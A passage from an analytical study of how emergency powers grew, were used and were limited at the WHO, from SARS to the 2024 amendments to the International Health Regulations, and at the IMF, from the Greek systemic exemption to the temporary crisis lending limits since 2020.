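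A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations under Article 15 on travel, vaccination, quarantine or the refusal of entry. States do not have to follow them. They expire after three months, but this gives members little control because the Director-General can extend them until the second annual Assembly after the declaration without asking the members.

The new rules also give the recommendations some legal weight. Under Article 43, a state that goes further than the WHO advises and obstructs travel or trade must justify its measures and review them within three months. But the recommendations are now addressed to states and no longer to travelers, which Heath reads as a modest rollback and probably a reaction to SARS. The change makes little practical difference, because the WHO publishes its recommendations, and tourists will avoid a city whether the advice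 is addressed to them or to their governments.

The Emergency Committee is the main new check on the Director-General. The Director-General selects its members from a list of experts and, after hearing their views, makes the "final determination" under Article 49. Kamradt-Scott considers the duty to consult the committee and the affected state an important restraint. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call it very weak, because the Director-General is free to disagree with both. Think Global Health's *Reforming WHO* describes a more recent case in which a Director-General declared an emergency without first convening the committee. The skeptics are right about the law, but the committee had more influence in practice than its formal position suggests, since every declaration between 2009 and 2016 followed its advice.

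| Power | Practice in 2003 | Regulations of 2005 | Likely without SARS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using unofficial reports | Relied on them from the start | Allowed, after asking the state to verify | Almost certainly, since members had approved it in 2001 |
| Acting on any serious disease | Treated a new disease as a global threat | All diseases covered | Probably, since the secretariat had already proposed it |
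| Declaring an emergency | Issued an alert with no special legal status | Director-General decides after consultation | The concept probably; the Director-General's final say is less certain |
| Recommending travel restrictions | Warned travelers directly | Time-limited advice to states during a PHEIC | Less likely in this form, since earlier drafts were vague |

SARS probably affected the timing of the reform and the Director-General's personal role more than the reform's general direction. The stalled negotiations ended within two years of the outbreak. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this to precedent. Before SARS, the staff could offer only a proposal, but afterward they could point to an emergency in which the same kind of measures had worked. All members accepted the new rules, some grudgingly.

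The result is codification with limits. Most of this reform had already been proposed, which partly answers Vabulas's question of whether a ratchet may simply be a reform.

### The emergency trap and swine flu

Once emergency powers are written into an organization's rules, its head may start to use them more readily. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call this the "emergency trap". Their argument builds on securitization, which means presenting a problem as a threat to survival so that people accept measures they would normally reject. Codified powers make this easier because the head no longer needs anyone's permission to declare an emergency. They also give the head more reason to declare one, since a declaration extends the organization's reach and the public will blame a leader who could have acted and did not. Courts, parliaments and the press can restrain a national government that overreacts,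 but they have much less power over an international organization.

The ratchet and the trap are separate claims, because a power can last for decades but rarely be used, and members can abolish a power soon after an organization's head has used it too often. Evidence for the trap would have to show that Directors-General declared emergencies for lesser threats than they would have without the 2005 regulations.

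Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen test the argument on the 2009 outbreak of influenza A(H1N1), or swine flu. The first cases appeared in Mexico in March, and by mid-April the country had attributed more than 60 deaths to the virus, which seemed to kill an unusual number of young adults. On 25 April Margaret Chan, who had become Director-General in 2007, declared the first PHEIC on the advice of the Emergency Committee. The WHO named only the committee's chair and kept the other members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure.

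The WHO ranked influenza outbreaks on a scale of six phases, and phase 6 meant that a pandemic was under way. Its website had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In early May the WHO removed this phrase without public discussion, so that only the geographical spread of the virus counted. On 11 June it moved to phase 6, the alert that cost governments the most money.

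Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a pandemic, and the alert directly activated eleven of these contracts. The governments were left with large unused stocks because the disease proved no more severe than seasonal influenza. Most European governments later said that the alert had been critical to their decision to buy vaccine. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen advise some caution about such explanations because the governments had an obvious motive to share the blame.

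Parts of this story fit the trap well. Chan could declare an emergency without a vote by member states, and her staff could change the description of a pandemic during an outbreak. Outside experts who doubted that the virus was dangerous had little influence until the alarm had passed.

But the contracts depended on the pandemic phases, which the WHO had introduced in its influenza planning guidance in 1999, four years before SARS, and not in the 2005 regulations. Chan could therefore have announced a pandemic, and triggered the purchases, even if members had never codified the emergency powers. The governments had also chosen to tie their contracts to the WHO's alert. The April declaration was reasonable on the evidence of the time, since a PHEIC requires only a risk of international spread and a possible need for coordination.

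The years after swine flu are harder still to reconcile with the trap. Chan did not declare another emergency until May 2014, over the spread of polio. In the meantime MERS, a new coronavirus disease, had appeared in the Middle East and killed a much larger share of its known patients than SARS had. Chan convened an Emergency Committee on MERS in July 2013 and repeatedly afterwards, but the committee never recommended declaring an emergency and she never declared one. Heath notes the view that the WHO was reading the definition of an emergency rather narrowly.

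One reason for this restraint may be opposition to the language of security. In *Global Health Security and Its Discontents*, Kamradt-Scott (2015) describes criticism from academics and a small but vocal group of member states, and says the secretariat responded by playing down its security role. The trap depends on emergencies strengthening an organization. If a declaration brings accusations and inquiries, the head of the organization has a reason to avoid the next one. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen allow for this, since they argue that outside scrutiny and better rules can contain the trap.

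### Concessions on procedure

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators with no authority over the WHO, opened a public inquiry into the swine flu response in early 2010. In June it passed a resolution that criticized grave shortcomings in how the WHO had reached its decisions and called for the greatest possible transparency. In August Chan announced the pandemic was over, and the WHO published the names of the Emergency Committee's members. Many had close ties to drug companies that had profited from the response.

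The WHO conducted its own review under the regulations. Chan appointed the reviewers, which limited their independence, but they held public sessions and heard outside critics. They found no direct evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions. They did criticize the secrecy of the Emergency Committee and the WHO's handling of its experts' conflicts of interest. They accepted that the new wording of the definition matched what the WHO had always intended, but faulted the WHO for failing to dispel the suspicion that it had changed the criteria to suit the outbreak. The World Health Assembly endorsed the findings and asked the Director-General to report on what the secretariat did about them.

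For later emergencies, the WHO published the committee members' names while the committee was still working. In 2013 it issued new influenza guidance that encouraged governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments rather than on the global pandemic phase. This made it less likely that a single WHO announcement would again commit governments to large spending.

Kreuder-Sonnen's book treats the outcome as a rollback of the WHO's emergency powers. This is accurate for the committee's secrecy, which the WHO gave up because of outside criticism, but misleading for the power to declare an emergency. The members did not amend Article 12 or Article 49, and the Director-General still appointed the committee and could still overrule it. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggested a much stronger limit, under which one body would decide whether there is an emergency and another would choose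 the measures, but they found no sign that anyone had considered it.

The Director-General therefore kept the legal power to declare an emergency, and the concessions concerned how to use it. The proportionality theory would predict a harsher result after an apparent overreaction, although it does allow for new limits short of abolition. The criticism may have had a larger effect on the Director-General's willingness to use the power, which would not appear in the formal rules.

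### Ebola, 2014

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. The virus spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone and, for the first time, widely in large cities. In June Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. About 11,000 people had died by the end of the epidemic.

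The regulations did not cause the delay. The disease had crossed a border by the end of March, and Chan could have convened the committee at any time without the consent of the three governments. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO officials were discussing a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and harm their economies.

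In 2003, Brundtland issued the first SARS travel warning three weeks after the global alert, although she had no explicit authority to issue such warnings. Chan had the legal power to declare an emergency over Ebola but took more than four months to use it. However, SARS was an unknown disease that had reached some of the world's richest cities, while the WHO had dealt with Ebola before. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had mostly occurred in remote areas of central Africa and ended without an international emergency. Staff who expected this one to end the same way were following established practice, though by June they had good reason to doubt that it would.

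The WHO was also in a poor position to act. Members had cut its budget for responding to outbreaks and crises by about half for 2014 and 2015. Its regional directors, who owed their positions mainly to the governments in their regions, appointed the field staff there. The Director-General had clear authority to declare an emergency but much less control over the staff who would have to respond.

Swine flu may have contributed to the delay, since Chan had been through two inquiries into a declaration that many considered excessive. This is hard to prove, and worries about the affected governments, lack of money and experience with earlier outbreaks could explain the delay on their own. Heath thinks the more basic problem is that medical evidence cannot settle whether an outbreak justifies extraordinary powers, because that is a political judgment. An organization that bases its authority on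 expertise will therefore struggle to defend its decision either way.

The declaration also had less effect than the travel warnings of 2003. Chan advised against general bans on travel and trade, but dozens of countries restricted travel from the region. The regulations provide no way to force states to comply. In September 2014 the UN Secretary-General created a separate mission to lead the international response. The mission took over part of the role that the WHO has under its constitution.

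### Money, staff and the emergency program

According to The BMJ's *Global health disruptors* (2018), the Ebola epidemic left the WHO in a crisis of confidence but also convinced people that the world needed a strong WHO. Some commentators wanted to replace it, but the member states chose to strengthen it. In January 2015 the Executive Board held a special session on Ebola, affirmed the Director-General's authority in emergencies and promised more permanent resources. In May the Assembly agreed to create a contingency fund and a global emergency workforce.

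A year later the Assembly approved the WHO Health Emergencies Programme. It gave emergency staff in Geneva, the regional offices and the country offices a common budget and a single chain of command under the Director-General. This addressed one of the main weaknesses of 2014, when the Director-General could declare an emergency but did not fully control the response. An independent committee oversaw the programme and reported to the member states.

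The contingency fund was meant to let the Director-General pay for the first weeks of a response before donors could contribute. Members set a target of $100 million, but by 14 November 2016 the WHO had received contributions and pledges of only $33.7 million, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*. It had allocated $18.2 million to crises ranging from cholera in Yemen to a hurricane in Haiti. The Director-General could spend this money quickly but relied on donors to replace it. The BMJ judged the reforms important but partial, which seems right.

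The WHO did too little about Ebola, and members reacted very differently than they had to swine flu. They left the power to declare emergencies unchanged, so the authority granted in 2005 continued. The secretariat gained capabilities, and the Director-General gained discretion over staff and money inside the organization. These gains count as codified with limits because members made the program permanent and attached an oversight committee to it. They came from deliberate decisions after the crisis rather than from anything Chan had seized during it.

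Chan acted much faster in the next emergency. On 1 February 2016 she convened the committee to discuss clusters of birth defects and neurological disorders in areas affected by the Zika virus, and she declared a PHEIC the same day, before scientists had established that the virus was the cause. The blame she had received over Ebola, one of the pressures Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe, probably made her less willing to wait. But she still followed the committee's advice when it twice recommended against a declaration that year over a yellow fever epidemic in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

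## The IMF's crisis lending rules since 2010

The IMF's Executive Board can change most of its lending rules in a single meeting, whereas the WHO's members needed ten years to revise the International Health Regulations. The Board has repeatedly changed lending rules during crises since 2010. Only some of these changes had expiry dates, so the IMF is a good case for studying what expiry dates achieve.

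### Exceptional access

In early 2010, a member could normally borrow up to 200 percent of its IMF quota in any one year and owe up to 600 percent in total. The IMF calls lending above these limits exceptional access.

Until 2002 the IMF made such loans under a clause about "exceptional circumstances", a term it had deliberately left undefined. Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*, counts eleven loans of this kind between 1995 and 2002. Staff then warned that with so much discretion the IMF might give in to pressure to lend to governments whose debts were probably unsustainable. The Board responded by adopting four criteria:

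- The country needs more money than the normal limits allow.
- There is a "high probability" that its public debt is sustainable in the medium term.
- It has prospects of borrowing from private lenders again while it still owes the IMF money.
- Its economic program has a reasonably strong prospect of success.

Debt is sustainable, roughly, if a government can keep paying it with feasible policies. In practice, IMF staff ask whether the ratio of debt to national income will stop rising within a few years and then fall. The "high probability" requirement adds a margin for bad luck. If staff could not certify that debt was sustainable with high probability, the IMF could make an exceptional loan only if something else improved the country's position, usually a restructuring in which private lenders accepted smaller or later repayments.

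Management also had to consult the Board before finishing negotiations on a large loan. The Board had considered a further criterion for crises that might spread to other countries, but many directors thought it would favor large members.

### Greece in May 2010

European governments had ruled out restructuring Greece's debt by the time the IMF joined the negotiations. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and several euro-area governments opposed a restructuring, and Greece agreed to forgo one as a condition of their help.

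The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Board and not to management, found that senior staff were divided into three groups over Greece. One thought Greece could recover without a restructuring. Another doubted that the debt was sustainable and thought a restructuring would be manageable. The third also doubted that the debt was sustainable, but believed there was too little time to restructure before a large payment fell due later in May, or that panic might spread while Europe had no rescue fund to contain it.

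They compromised by calling the debt sustainable, but not with a high probability. Schadler questions whether many of the people involved believed this, since most of those interviewed thought the debt was either clearly sustainable or clearly not. The compromise meant that Greece failed the second criterion. Management therefore asked the Board to add what became known as the systemic exemption, which would let the IMF lend in such a case if there was "a high risk of international systemic spillovers".

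In *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis*, de Las Casas (2016) established from interviews and internal documents that the Board had almost no notice before it met to consider Greece's loan. Directors normally receive the papers for a loan two weeks ahead, but they received these on 5 and 6 May for a meeting on Sunday, 9 May. The loan was €30 billion, a record 3,200 percent of Greece's quota.

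The rule change took up three sentences of the staff report, inside the routine assessment of whether Greece met the criteria. Management had been considering how to make the change since at least the end of April. At an internal meeting, some officials worried that changing the policy would damage confidence in the program, and staff noted that they could make the change quietly by putting it in the report. In mid-April, staff had told directors in a note that Greece could meet all four criteria if it carried out a strong program. The evaluators found no written evidence that anyone corrected this claim before 5 May.

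One director raised the issue during the meeting, and several others then said they had not realized how much the sentences would change. Some suggested an exception for Greece alone, but the IMF's chief lawyer replied that the Board could not exempt a single country from a general policy. When asked whether the criteria were only guidance that the Board could set aside, the lawyer said they were binding. Approving the loan also meant approving the exemption, and nobody voted against or abstained. One director later told the evaluators they had felt "cornered". The IMF's press release did not mention the new rule.

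### Management's choice or Europe's

The evaluation office concluded that the exemption was an internal IMF matter and that the euro area had not asked for it. Schadler likewise found no evidence that government officials were directly involved. Many of those interviewed had not been fully aware that the criteria existed.

But the exemption solved a problem that European governments had created by deciding against restructuring. The Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, went along with their decision, and IMF management was eager to take part in the rescue. Euro-area countries held about a third of the Board's votes and had publicly committed to the program a week before the Board met. Members with a majority of the votes also preferred to avoid restructuring.

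Management therefore had a good deal of freedom over how to word and present the exemption, but much less over whether Greece's creditors should take losses. De Las Casas suggests that management increased its power by involving the Board as little as possible. He also mentions the speed of the crisis and the fear of leaks, which are reasonable explanations for some of the secrecy but not for management's failure to point out the rule change even in the confidential papers for the meeting.

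The evidence is incomplete because the evaluators did not see every document and the IMF does not have to keep minutes of informal Board meetings. IMF officials also had some reason to remember the exemption as a professional compromise rather than a concession to Europe. Still, so many government officials were unfamiliar with the criteria that a European government is unlikely to have designed the exemption.

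The Board gave management this power by approving the exemption before the IMF lent any money under it, but many directors learned only during the meeting what they were approving.

### Ireland, Portugal and the repeal

Several directors wanted to revisit the exemption soon after the Greek decision. But it had no expiry date that would have forced a review, and the Board did not discuss it again for three years.

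Management meanwhile used the exemption for Ireland in December 2010 and Portugal in May 2011. Ireland received €22.5 billion and Portugal €26 billion, each more than 2,300 percent of quota. The IMF also relied on the exemption at every later review of the Greek, Irish and Portuguese loans. Directors had more warning than in the Greek case, because the risk to other countries was already mentioned in the first notes to the Board on Ireland and Portugal, but they still learned late how much the IMF would lend.

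The Irish case also shows how little independence the exemption gave the staff. IMF staff wanted some senior creditors of Ireland's failed banks to take losses, but leading governments disagreed. In late November 2010, the G-7 finance ministers discussed the question in a teleconference with Strauss-Kahn and the president of the European Central Bank. The Troika (the joint team of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF) then ruled out such losses, before the Board had discussed them.

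The results in Greece weakened the case for the exemption. The IMF had expected public debt to stabilize at about 150 percent of national income, but it reached 177 percent in 2014, even after private lenders accepted a restructuring in 2012. An internal IMF evaluation concluded in 2013 that an earlier restructuring would have been better for Greece. By waiting, European governments and the IMF allowed many private lenders to get their money out, which left less private debt to reduce.

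The Board held a seminar on the lending rules in 2013. Staff proposed abolishing the exemption in 2014 and developed the proposal further in 2015, and the Board agreed on 20 January 2016. The IMF (2016) argued that the exemption let governments put off dealing with their debts and encouraged investors to expect a rescue. It also said that the exemption harmed the private lenders who stayed, because the IMF expects to be repaid before them, and that it might not even stop a panic from spreading, because the debt that worried investors was still there.

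The US Congress influenced the timing of the repeal. IMF members had agreed in 2010 to double the Fund's quotas, but the reform could not take effect without US approval. Congress approved it in December 2015 and, in the same law, required the Treasury to seek the exemption's repeal. The quota reform took effect on 26 January 2016, six days after the Board repealed the exemption. Since staff had proposed repeal in 2014, Congress probably influenced the date more than the idea.

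A secretariat may ask for less discretion, as the IMF's did, because a strict rule can protect its officials from powerful members. This protection was one of the reasons for the 2002 criteria. When the rules forbid lending without a restructuring, staff can refuse a government's request for such a loan without having to win an argument about contagion.

### What replaced the exemption

Under the rule of 2016, what the IMF may do depends on how staff assess the country's debt:

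- If the debt is sustainable with high probability, the IMF can lend and expect the country to pay its other creditors on time.
- If the debt is clearly unsustainable, a restructuring or very generous help from others must first make it sustainable with high probability.
- If the debt is sustainable but not with high probability, the IMF can lend if financing from other sources improves the outlook and gives its own money enough protection.

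In the third situation, private lenders might agree to a reprofiling, which gives the country a few more years to repay, usually without reducing what it owes. Lenders who are still willing to lend might instead keep their money in the country. The Board set no preferred method, so the choice depends on the circumstances of each case.

The IMF can even lend without requiring a reprofiling if one would endanger the country's banks or other economies. Other governments must then provide money on easy terms and promise to ease them further if the debt outlook gets much worse. Without that promise, their terms must be generous enough from the start to make the debt sustainable with high probability. Directors expected the IMF to use this option rarely.

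The IMF might therefore still have lent to Greece in 2010 without changing the terms of the debt held by private creditors. But European governments would have had to bear more of the risk, whereas under the exemption the IMF only had to find that the crisis might spread.

Some discretion survived. Members rolled back the systemic exemption, but since 2016 the rules have allowed the IMF, within limits, to make exceptional loans when a country's debt is in doubt, which it could not do in 2009. The IMF's *Access Policy and Limits in the Credit Tranches* shows that the 2016 wording was still in force in 2026. Lending decisions also depend heavily on where staff draw the line between doubtful and unsustainable debt, which the IMF says requires significant judgment.

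### Temporary rules since 2020

When COVID-19 closed much of the world economy in 2020, dozens of countries needed money too quickly to negotiate a full program. The IMF already had two emergency loan facilities for such cases. The Rapid Financing Instrument is open to all members, and the Rapid Credit Facility lends to low-income countries on easier terms. Both pay out at once, with few conditions.

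The Board raised the limits on these loans in April 2020, at first for six months. It later adopted other crisis measures, most of them also temporary. Percentages in the table are shares of a member's quota.

| Measure | Adopted | First planned end | Extended | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual limit on emergency loans, raised from 50 to 100 percent | April 2020 | October 2020 | September 2020, March 2021 | Lapsed on 1 January 2022 |
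| Total limit under the Rapid Financing Instrument, raised from 100 to 150 percent | April 2020 | October 2020 | September 2020, March 2021, December 2021, June 2023 | Lapsed on 1 July 2024 |
| Total limit under the Rapid Credit Facility, raised from 100 to 150 percent | April 2020 | October 2020 | The same four dates, then October 2024 and November 2025 | In force; due to fall to 125 percent in January 2027 and 100 percent in January 2028 |
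| Food shock window | September 2022 | September 2023 | June 2023 | Lapsed at the end of March 2024 |
| Lending under exceptionally high uncertainty | March 2023 | None | Not needed | In force |
| General limits, raised from 145 to 200 percent a year and from 435 to 600 percent in total | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2024 | Codified in December 2024 |

Countries used the emergency loans heavily. According to the IMF's *Review of the Cumulative Access Limits Under the Rapid Credit Facility* (2025), 42 members have used the regular form of the Rapid Financing Instrument since April 2020, and 50 low-income countries have borrowed through the Rapid Credit Facility because of a sudden shock.

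These loans became a reason to keep the higher limits. With a total limit of 150 percent of quota, a low-income country that borrowed 100 percent in 2020 could borrow another 50 percent in the next emergency. If the limit returned to 100 percent, the country could borrow nothing until it had repaid part of the first loan, and repayments start only after five and a half years. Staff calculated that restoring the old limit in January 2026 would have left 22 of the 38 poorest pandemic borrowers able to borrow less than 15 percent of quota. Borrowers under the Rapid Financing Instrument start repaying after three and a quarter years, so the Board could end that instrument's higher limit sooner.

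Staff did not try to keep the higher limits indefinitely. When the Board extended the total limits in December 2021, it also endorsed a staff proposal to prepare an exit. Staff also proposed the gradual reduction now under way, which directors approved in November 2025 under a procedure for proposals that they agree need no formal discussion.

The food shock window was a smaller measure for countries struggling with the 2022 rise in food and fertilizer prices. The IMF's *The Fund's Financing Role* lists precise conditions for using it. A country could qualify, for example, if higher prices for imported cereals or fertilizer cost it at least 0.3 percent of national income over a year. Only six countries borrowed through the window, including Ukraine, Haiti and Malawi.

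The Board nevertheless extended the window for six months (Central Banking, *IMF extends food shock window despite low demand*, 2023). The IMF wanted more time to see whether it could safely let the window close. The window then closed, but its six users kept a higher total limit for emergency loans, which ends in December 2026 for Ukraine and in 2029 for the other five.

### Lending to a country at war

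An ordinary IMF program is supposed to solve a country's payment problems, and staff cannot honestly promise that when the country's future depends on a war. Before 2023, the IMF handled such cases with emergency loans. Staff cited Ukraine in 2022 as the clear example and considered Iraq in 2005 and Lebanon in 2007 partly similar.

In March 2023 the Board allowed full programs under "exceptionally high uncertainty". Staff have to design two scenarios, a normal one and a much worse one, and show that the program could work in both. Creditor governments have to promise enough debt relief for the normal scenario and commit to providing more if necessary. They and other donors also have to assure the IMF that the country will be able to repay the Fund. The IMF's *Changes to the Fund's Financing Assurances Policy* (2023) acknowledges that such loans carry considerable extra risk for the IMF.

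Reuters' *IMF approves rule change that would allow new Ukraine loan program* (2023) reported that the IMF was expected to use the change for Ukraine, and two weeks later the Board approved a $15.6 billion loan to the country. As with Greece, the IMF changed a general rule because a particular loan did not fit it. This time, however, staff completed a separate paper on the rule 13 days before the Board met, and directors decided on the rule before they voted on the loan.

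Executive Directors also insisted that management consult them early about any country in this position. Some wanted more extensive consultation than staff had proposed, and a few wanted a formal Board meeting. But the Board set no expiry date for the policy.

### The limits on ordinary lending

The last measure in the table applied to all members, not only those in an emergency. Under the IMF's *Temporary Modifications to the Fund's Annual and Cumulative Access Limits*, the Board raised the general limits for one year from 6 March 2023. In March 2024 it extended the higher limits until the end of that year, and in December 2024 it adopted them without an end date.

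The 2023 increase in borrowing limits continued a longer trend. During the financial crisis of 2009, the Board raised the general limit on total borrowing from 300 to 600 percent of quota. It lowered this to 435 percent in 2016, but only after quotas had roughly doubled. A typical member could borrow up to 300 percent of its old quota in 2008, 600 percent in 2009, about 870 percent in 2016 and about 1,200 percent from 2023.

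Part of this increase only kept pace with growth in prices, trade and government debts. Under a fixed limit, a country can borrow less and less relative to its needs. The Board therefore had a reason, largely unrelated to any crisis, to keep the 2023 limits, whereas the case for the food window largely disappeared as food prices fell.

The percentages will fall again if members complete the next quota increase, which they agreed in December 2023. Quotas would rise by half, and the IMF's *2024 Comprehensive Review of General Resources Account Access Limits* (2024) sets the new limits at 135 percent of quota a year and 405 percent in total. For a country whose quota rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the total limit would be $6.075 billion, slightly more than the present $6 billion. In April 2026 Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported that the US Congress had still not approved the increase,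 and in May the Board moved the deadline for members' consent to 15 November 2026.

### What the expiry dates achieved

None of the five temporary measures in the table ended on the date first planned. Three ended later, one is due to end in 2028, and the Board made one permanent. In July 2020 the Board also temporarily raised the annual limit on general lending. This increase ended in January 2022, together with the higher annual limits on emergency loans. Temporary measures at the IMF have usually ended late, after one or more renewals.

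That is still a better record than the systemic exemption's for members who want to limit emergency powers. The exemption lasted five years and eight months, and the Board never discussed it in the first three years. If it had been set to expire after one year, the Board would have had to decide whether to renew it in May 2011, the month it used the exemption for Portugal. Directors would almost certainly have renewed it, but they would have had to debate it openly, and supporters would have needed a majority.

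The Board may well put expiry dates on measures it already expects to end, in which case the dates explain only part of the difference. The temporary limits were also fairly uncontroversial. No large member had as much at stake in the food shock window as the euro area had in the Greek loan, so the IMF's record since 2020 cannot show whether a measure would expire on schedule if powerful governments wanted to keep it.

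### Who gained the discretion

Legally, all these changes widened what the Board may approve, because the Managing Director cannot make a loan alone. Some gave management more discretion than others.

Under the systemic exemption, staff judged both the debt and the risk of contagion. At the meeting on Greece, a director asked for an assessment of the wider regional risks and received no answer. Management could therefore make a very large loan possible with a claim the Board had little means of checking. Management gained less autonomy from the higher limits on emergency loans. It could propose larger amounts, but the country still had to meet the conditions for emergency help, and the Board voted on each loan. However, the IMF pays emergency loans in full at once, so directors cannot withhold a later installment.

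For countries at war, the Board decides on management's recommendation whether the uncertainty is exceptional, and it reconsiders the program at each review. Management also depends on governments outside the IMF's own procedures, because it cannot recommend such a program until creditors and donors give assurances. The 2016 rule on doubtful debts similarly makes management depend on governments when they provide the additional money.

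Management probably gained most from the higher general limits, although the exemption drew far more criticism. Suppose a country with a quota of $1 billion wants to borrow $5 billion in equal amounts over three years, or about $1.67 billion a year. Before March 2023, its limits would have been $1.45 billion a year and $4.35 billion in total, so the loan would have counted as exceptional access. Management would have had to consult the Board during the negotiations, and the country would have had to meet all four criteria. Under the present limits, it is an ordinary loan. Staff must still find the debt sustainable and the Board must still approve the program, but management can finish the negotiations without the early consultation that the Board introduced to keep control of large loans.

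## The WHO during and after COVID-19

When COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General since 2017, already had the emergency powers that members had written into the International Health Regulations after SARS. The pandemic tested these powers on a far larger scale than before, and members then spent years negotiating over whether to extend them.

### From the first reports to May 2023

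As in 2003, the WHO learned of the outbreak from unofficial sources. China then confirmed it, but described a "SARS-like" virus, which wrongly suggested that the disease did not spread easily between people. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) says such delays and inaccuracies probably slowed the international response. Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members disagreed, and he did not declare an emergency. He flew to Beijing, convened the committee again and, on its advice, declared a PHEIC on 30 January.

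On 11 March Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. This had no legal effect because the regulations did not mention pandemics. But many governments had done little after the legal alert in January, and waited until around the time he used the word to take drastic measures.

The emergency lasted until 5 May 2023, when Tedros ended it on the committee's advice. Temporary recommendations cannot continue past the second Assembly after the declaration, which was in May 2021, but he was still issuing them in early 2023. The WHO had already exceeded the same limit with polio. The limit restrains a Director-General very little if each renewed finding of an emergency restarts it, as a defender of the practice could argue.

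Tedros could not send investigators into a country without its consent. A joint mission visited China in February 2020 because the Chinese government agreed to it. The international team studying the origins of the virus reached Wuhan only in January 2021, and Tedros said afterwards that its members had struggled to get raw data. China rejected his plan for a second phase that July. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to share information, but the WHO cannot force them to.

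In January 2020 the WHO Director-General recommended against restrictions on travel and trade, but most countries imposed them. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans, which Phelan and Gostin think give countries an incentive to report the next outbreak late. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response at the World Health Assembly's request concluded that the International Health Regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

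The WHO was more careful with China during COVID-19 than during SARS, when its officials publicly criticized the government. In January 2020 Tedros praised China's openness, while recordings obtained by the Associated Press show his staff complaining privately that China was slow to share data. He may have thought praise was necessary to get a mission into the country. Either way, his formal powers did not let him bypass a large member state whose cooperation he needed.

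### Supplies and vaccines

The secretariat's largest new role was in supply. In April 2020 the WHO, several governments and a group of health organizations launched a partnership to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and share them among countries. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, pooled money to buy doses in bulk. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, managed the purchases, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, delivered most of the doses. The WHO wrote the rules for dividing the doses and assessed which vaccines were safe and effective enough for emergency use. It also worked with the World Food Programme to buy and ship masks, tests and oxygen equipment.

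COVAX hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped its billionth only in January 2022. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports for much of 2021. The WHO could recommend a fair allocation, but it could not make governments or manufacturers give up doses.

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had called for a joint effort in March 2020, and donors funded it voluntarily, so Tedros did not take on this role on his own authority. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, but some smaller projects continued, including a center in South Africa that teaches manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines.

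### Mpox and the divided committee

In May 2022 mpox, a relative of smallpox that had long circulated in parts of Africa, began spreading in Europe and the Americas, mainly among men who had sex with men. In June the Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July, and Tedros later said that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. He declared a PHEIC on 23 July, citing more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories and five deaths.

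In 2022 the Director-General overruled most of the committee's members, and it was the first time anyone in his position had declared an emergency without the committee's support. The regulations had always given him that discretion, but earlier practice had made the committee look more powerful than it was. He had handled a divided committee differently in January 2020, under the same rules. That time he waited a week for it to agree, and critics blamed him for the delay.

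The mpox declaration resembles the "emergency trap", in which the head of an organization declares emergencies more readily once the rules allow it. Some committee members thought the disease too mild and too concentrated in one group to justify the alarm. But mpox was spreading in dozens of countries where it had rarely or never appeared before, which is close to the definition of a PHEIC. The declaration did not trigger large vaccine contracts like those that had made swine flu so controversial, and Tedros ended it in May 2023. The episode shows that he had become more willing to act alone, but it is weaker evidence that he was acting on smaller threats.

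### The amendments of 2024

The United States started the revision of the regulations in January 2022, when the Biden administration submitted a broad package of amendments, partly because it preferred them to a new treaty. Other members followed, and a review committee had four months to examine more than 300 proposed changes. Several would have made the secretariat much stronger, but the Assembly left most of them out of the version it adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024.

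| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Let the WHO act on unofficial reports without first asking the state to verify them | Dropped; but if a state refuses help and the risk is serious, the WHO "should" now warn other states, where before it "may" have done so |
| Create an alert for events that fall short of an emergency | Dropped |
| Make the WHO's recommendations binding | Dropped; they remain "non-binding advice" |
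| Set up a body to check whether states comply | Replaced by a committee of states that supports implementation and cannot punish anyone |
| Create a new fund for developing countries | Replaced by a mechanism to coordinate existing sources of money |
| Promote fair access to vaccines and other health products | Adopted, mainly as a duty of the secretariat |

Governments wanted earlier warnings but, as Phelan and Gostin put it, "zealously defended their national sovereignty" when these required new duties of their own.

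The best-known change is a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General declares it by the same procedure as a PHEIC and makes the final decision. It applies only to a communicable disease that already counts as a PHEIC. The disease must also be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all of this. Finally, it must require a rapid international response that involves whole governments and societies.

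Declaring a pandemic emergency gives the Director-General no further powers. The amended International Health Regulations mostly add the new term wherever they already referred to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The term is useful as a signal, because governments that dismissed the PHEIC declared in January 2020 might respond to the word "pandemic". It also lets a Director-General declare a PHEIC while stating that it is not a pandemic emergency, which could make overreaction less likely.

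The secretariat's 2020 role in supplying health products now has a legal basis. In an emergency, the secretariat must work to remove barriers to health products, and the Director-General must publish assessments of what countries need and what is available. States promise to help only as far as their laws and resources permit. The secretariat therefore gained a duty that it cannot fulfil unless others pay and cooperate.

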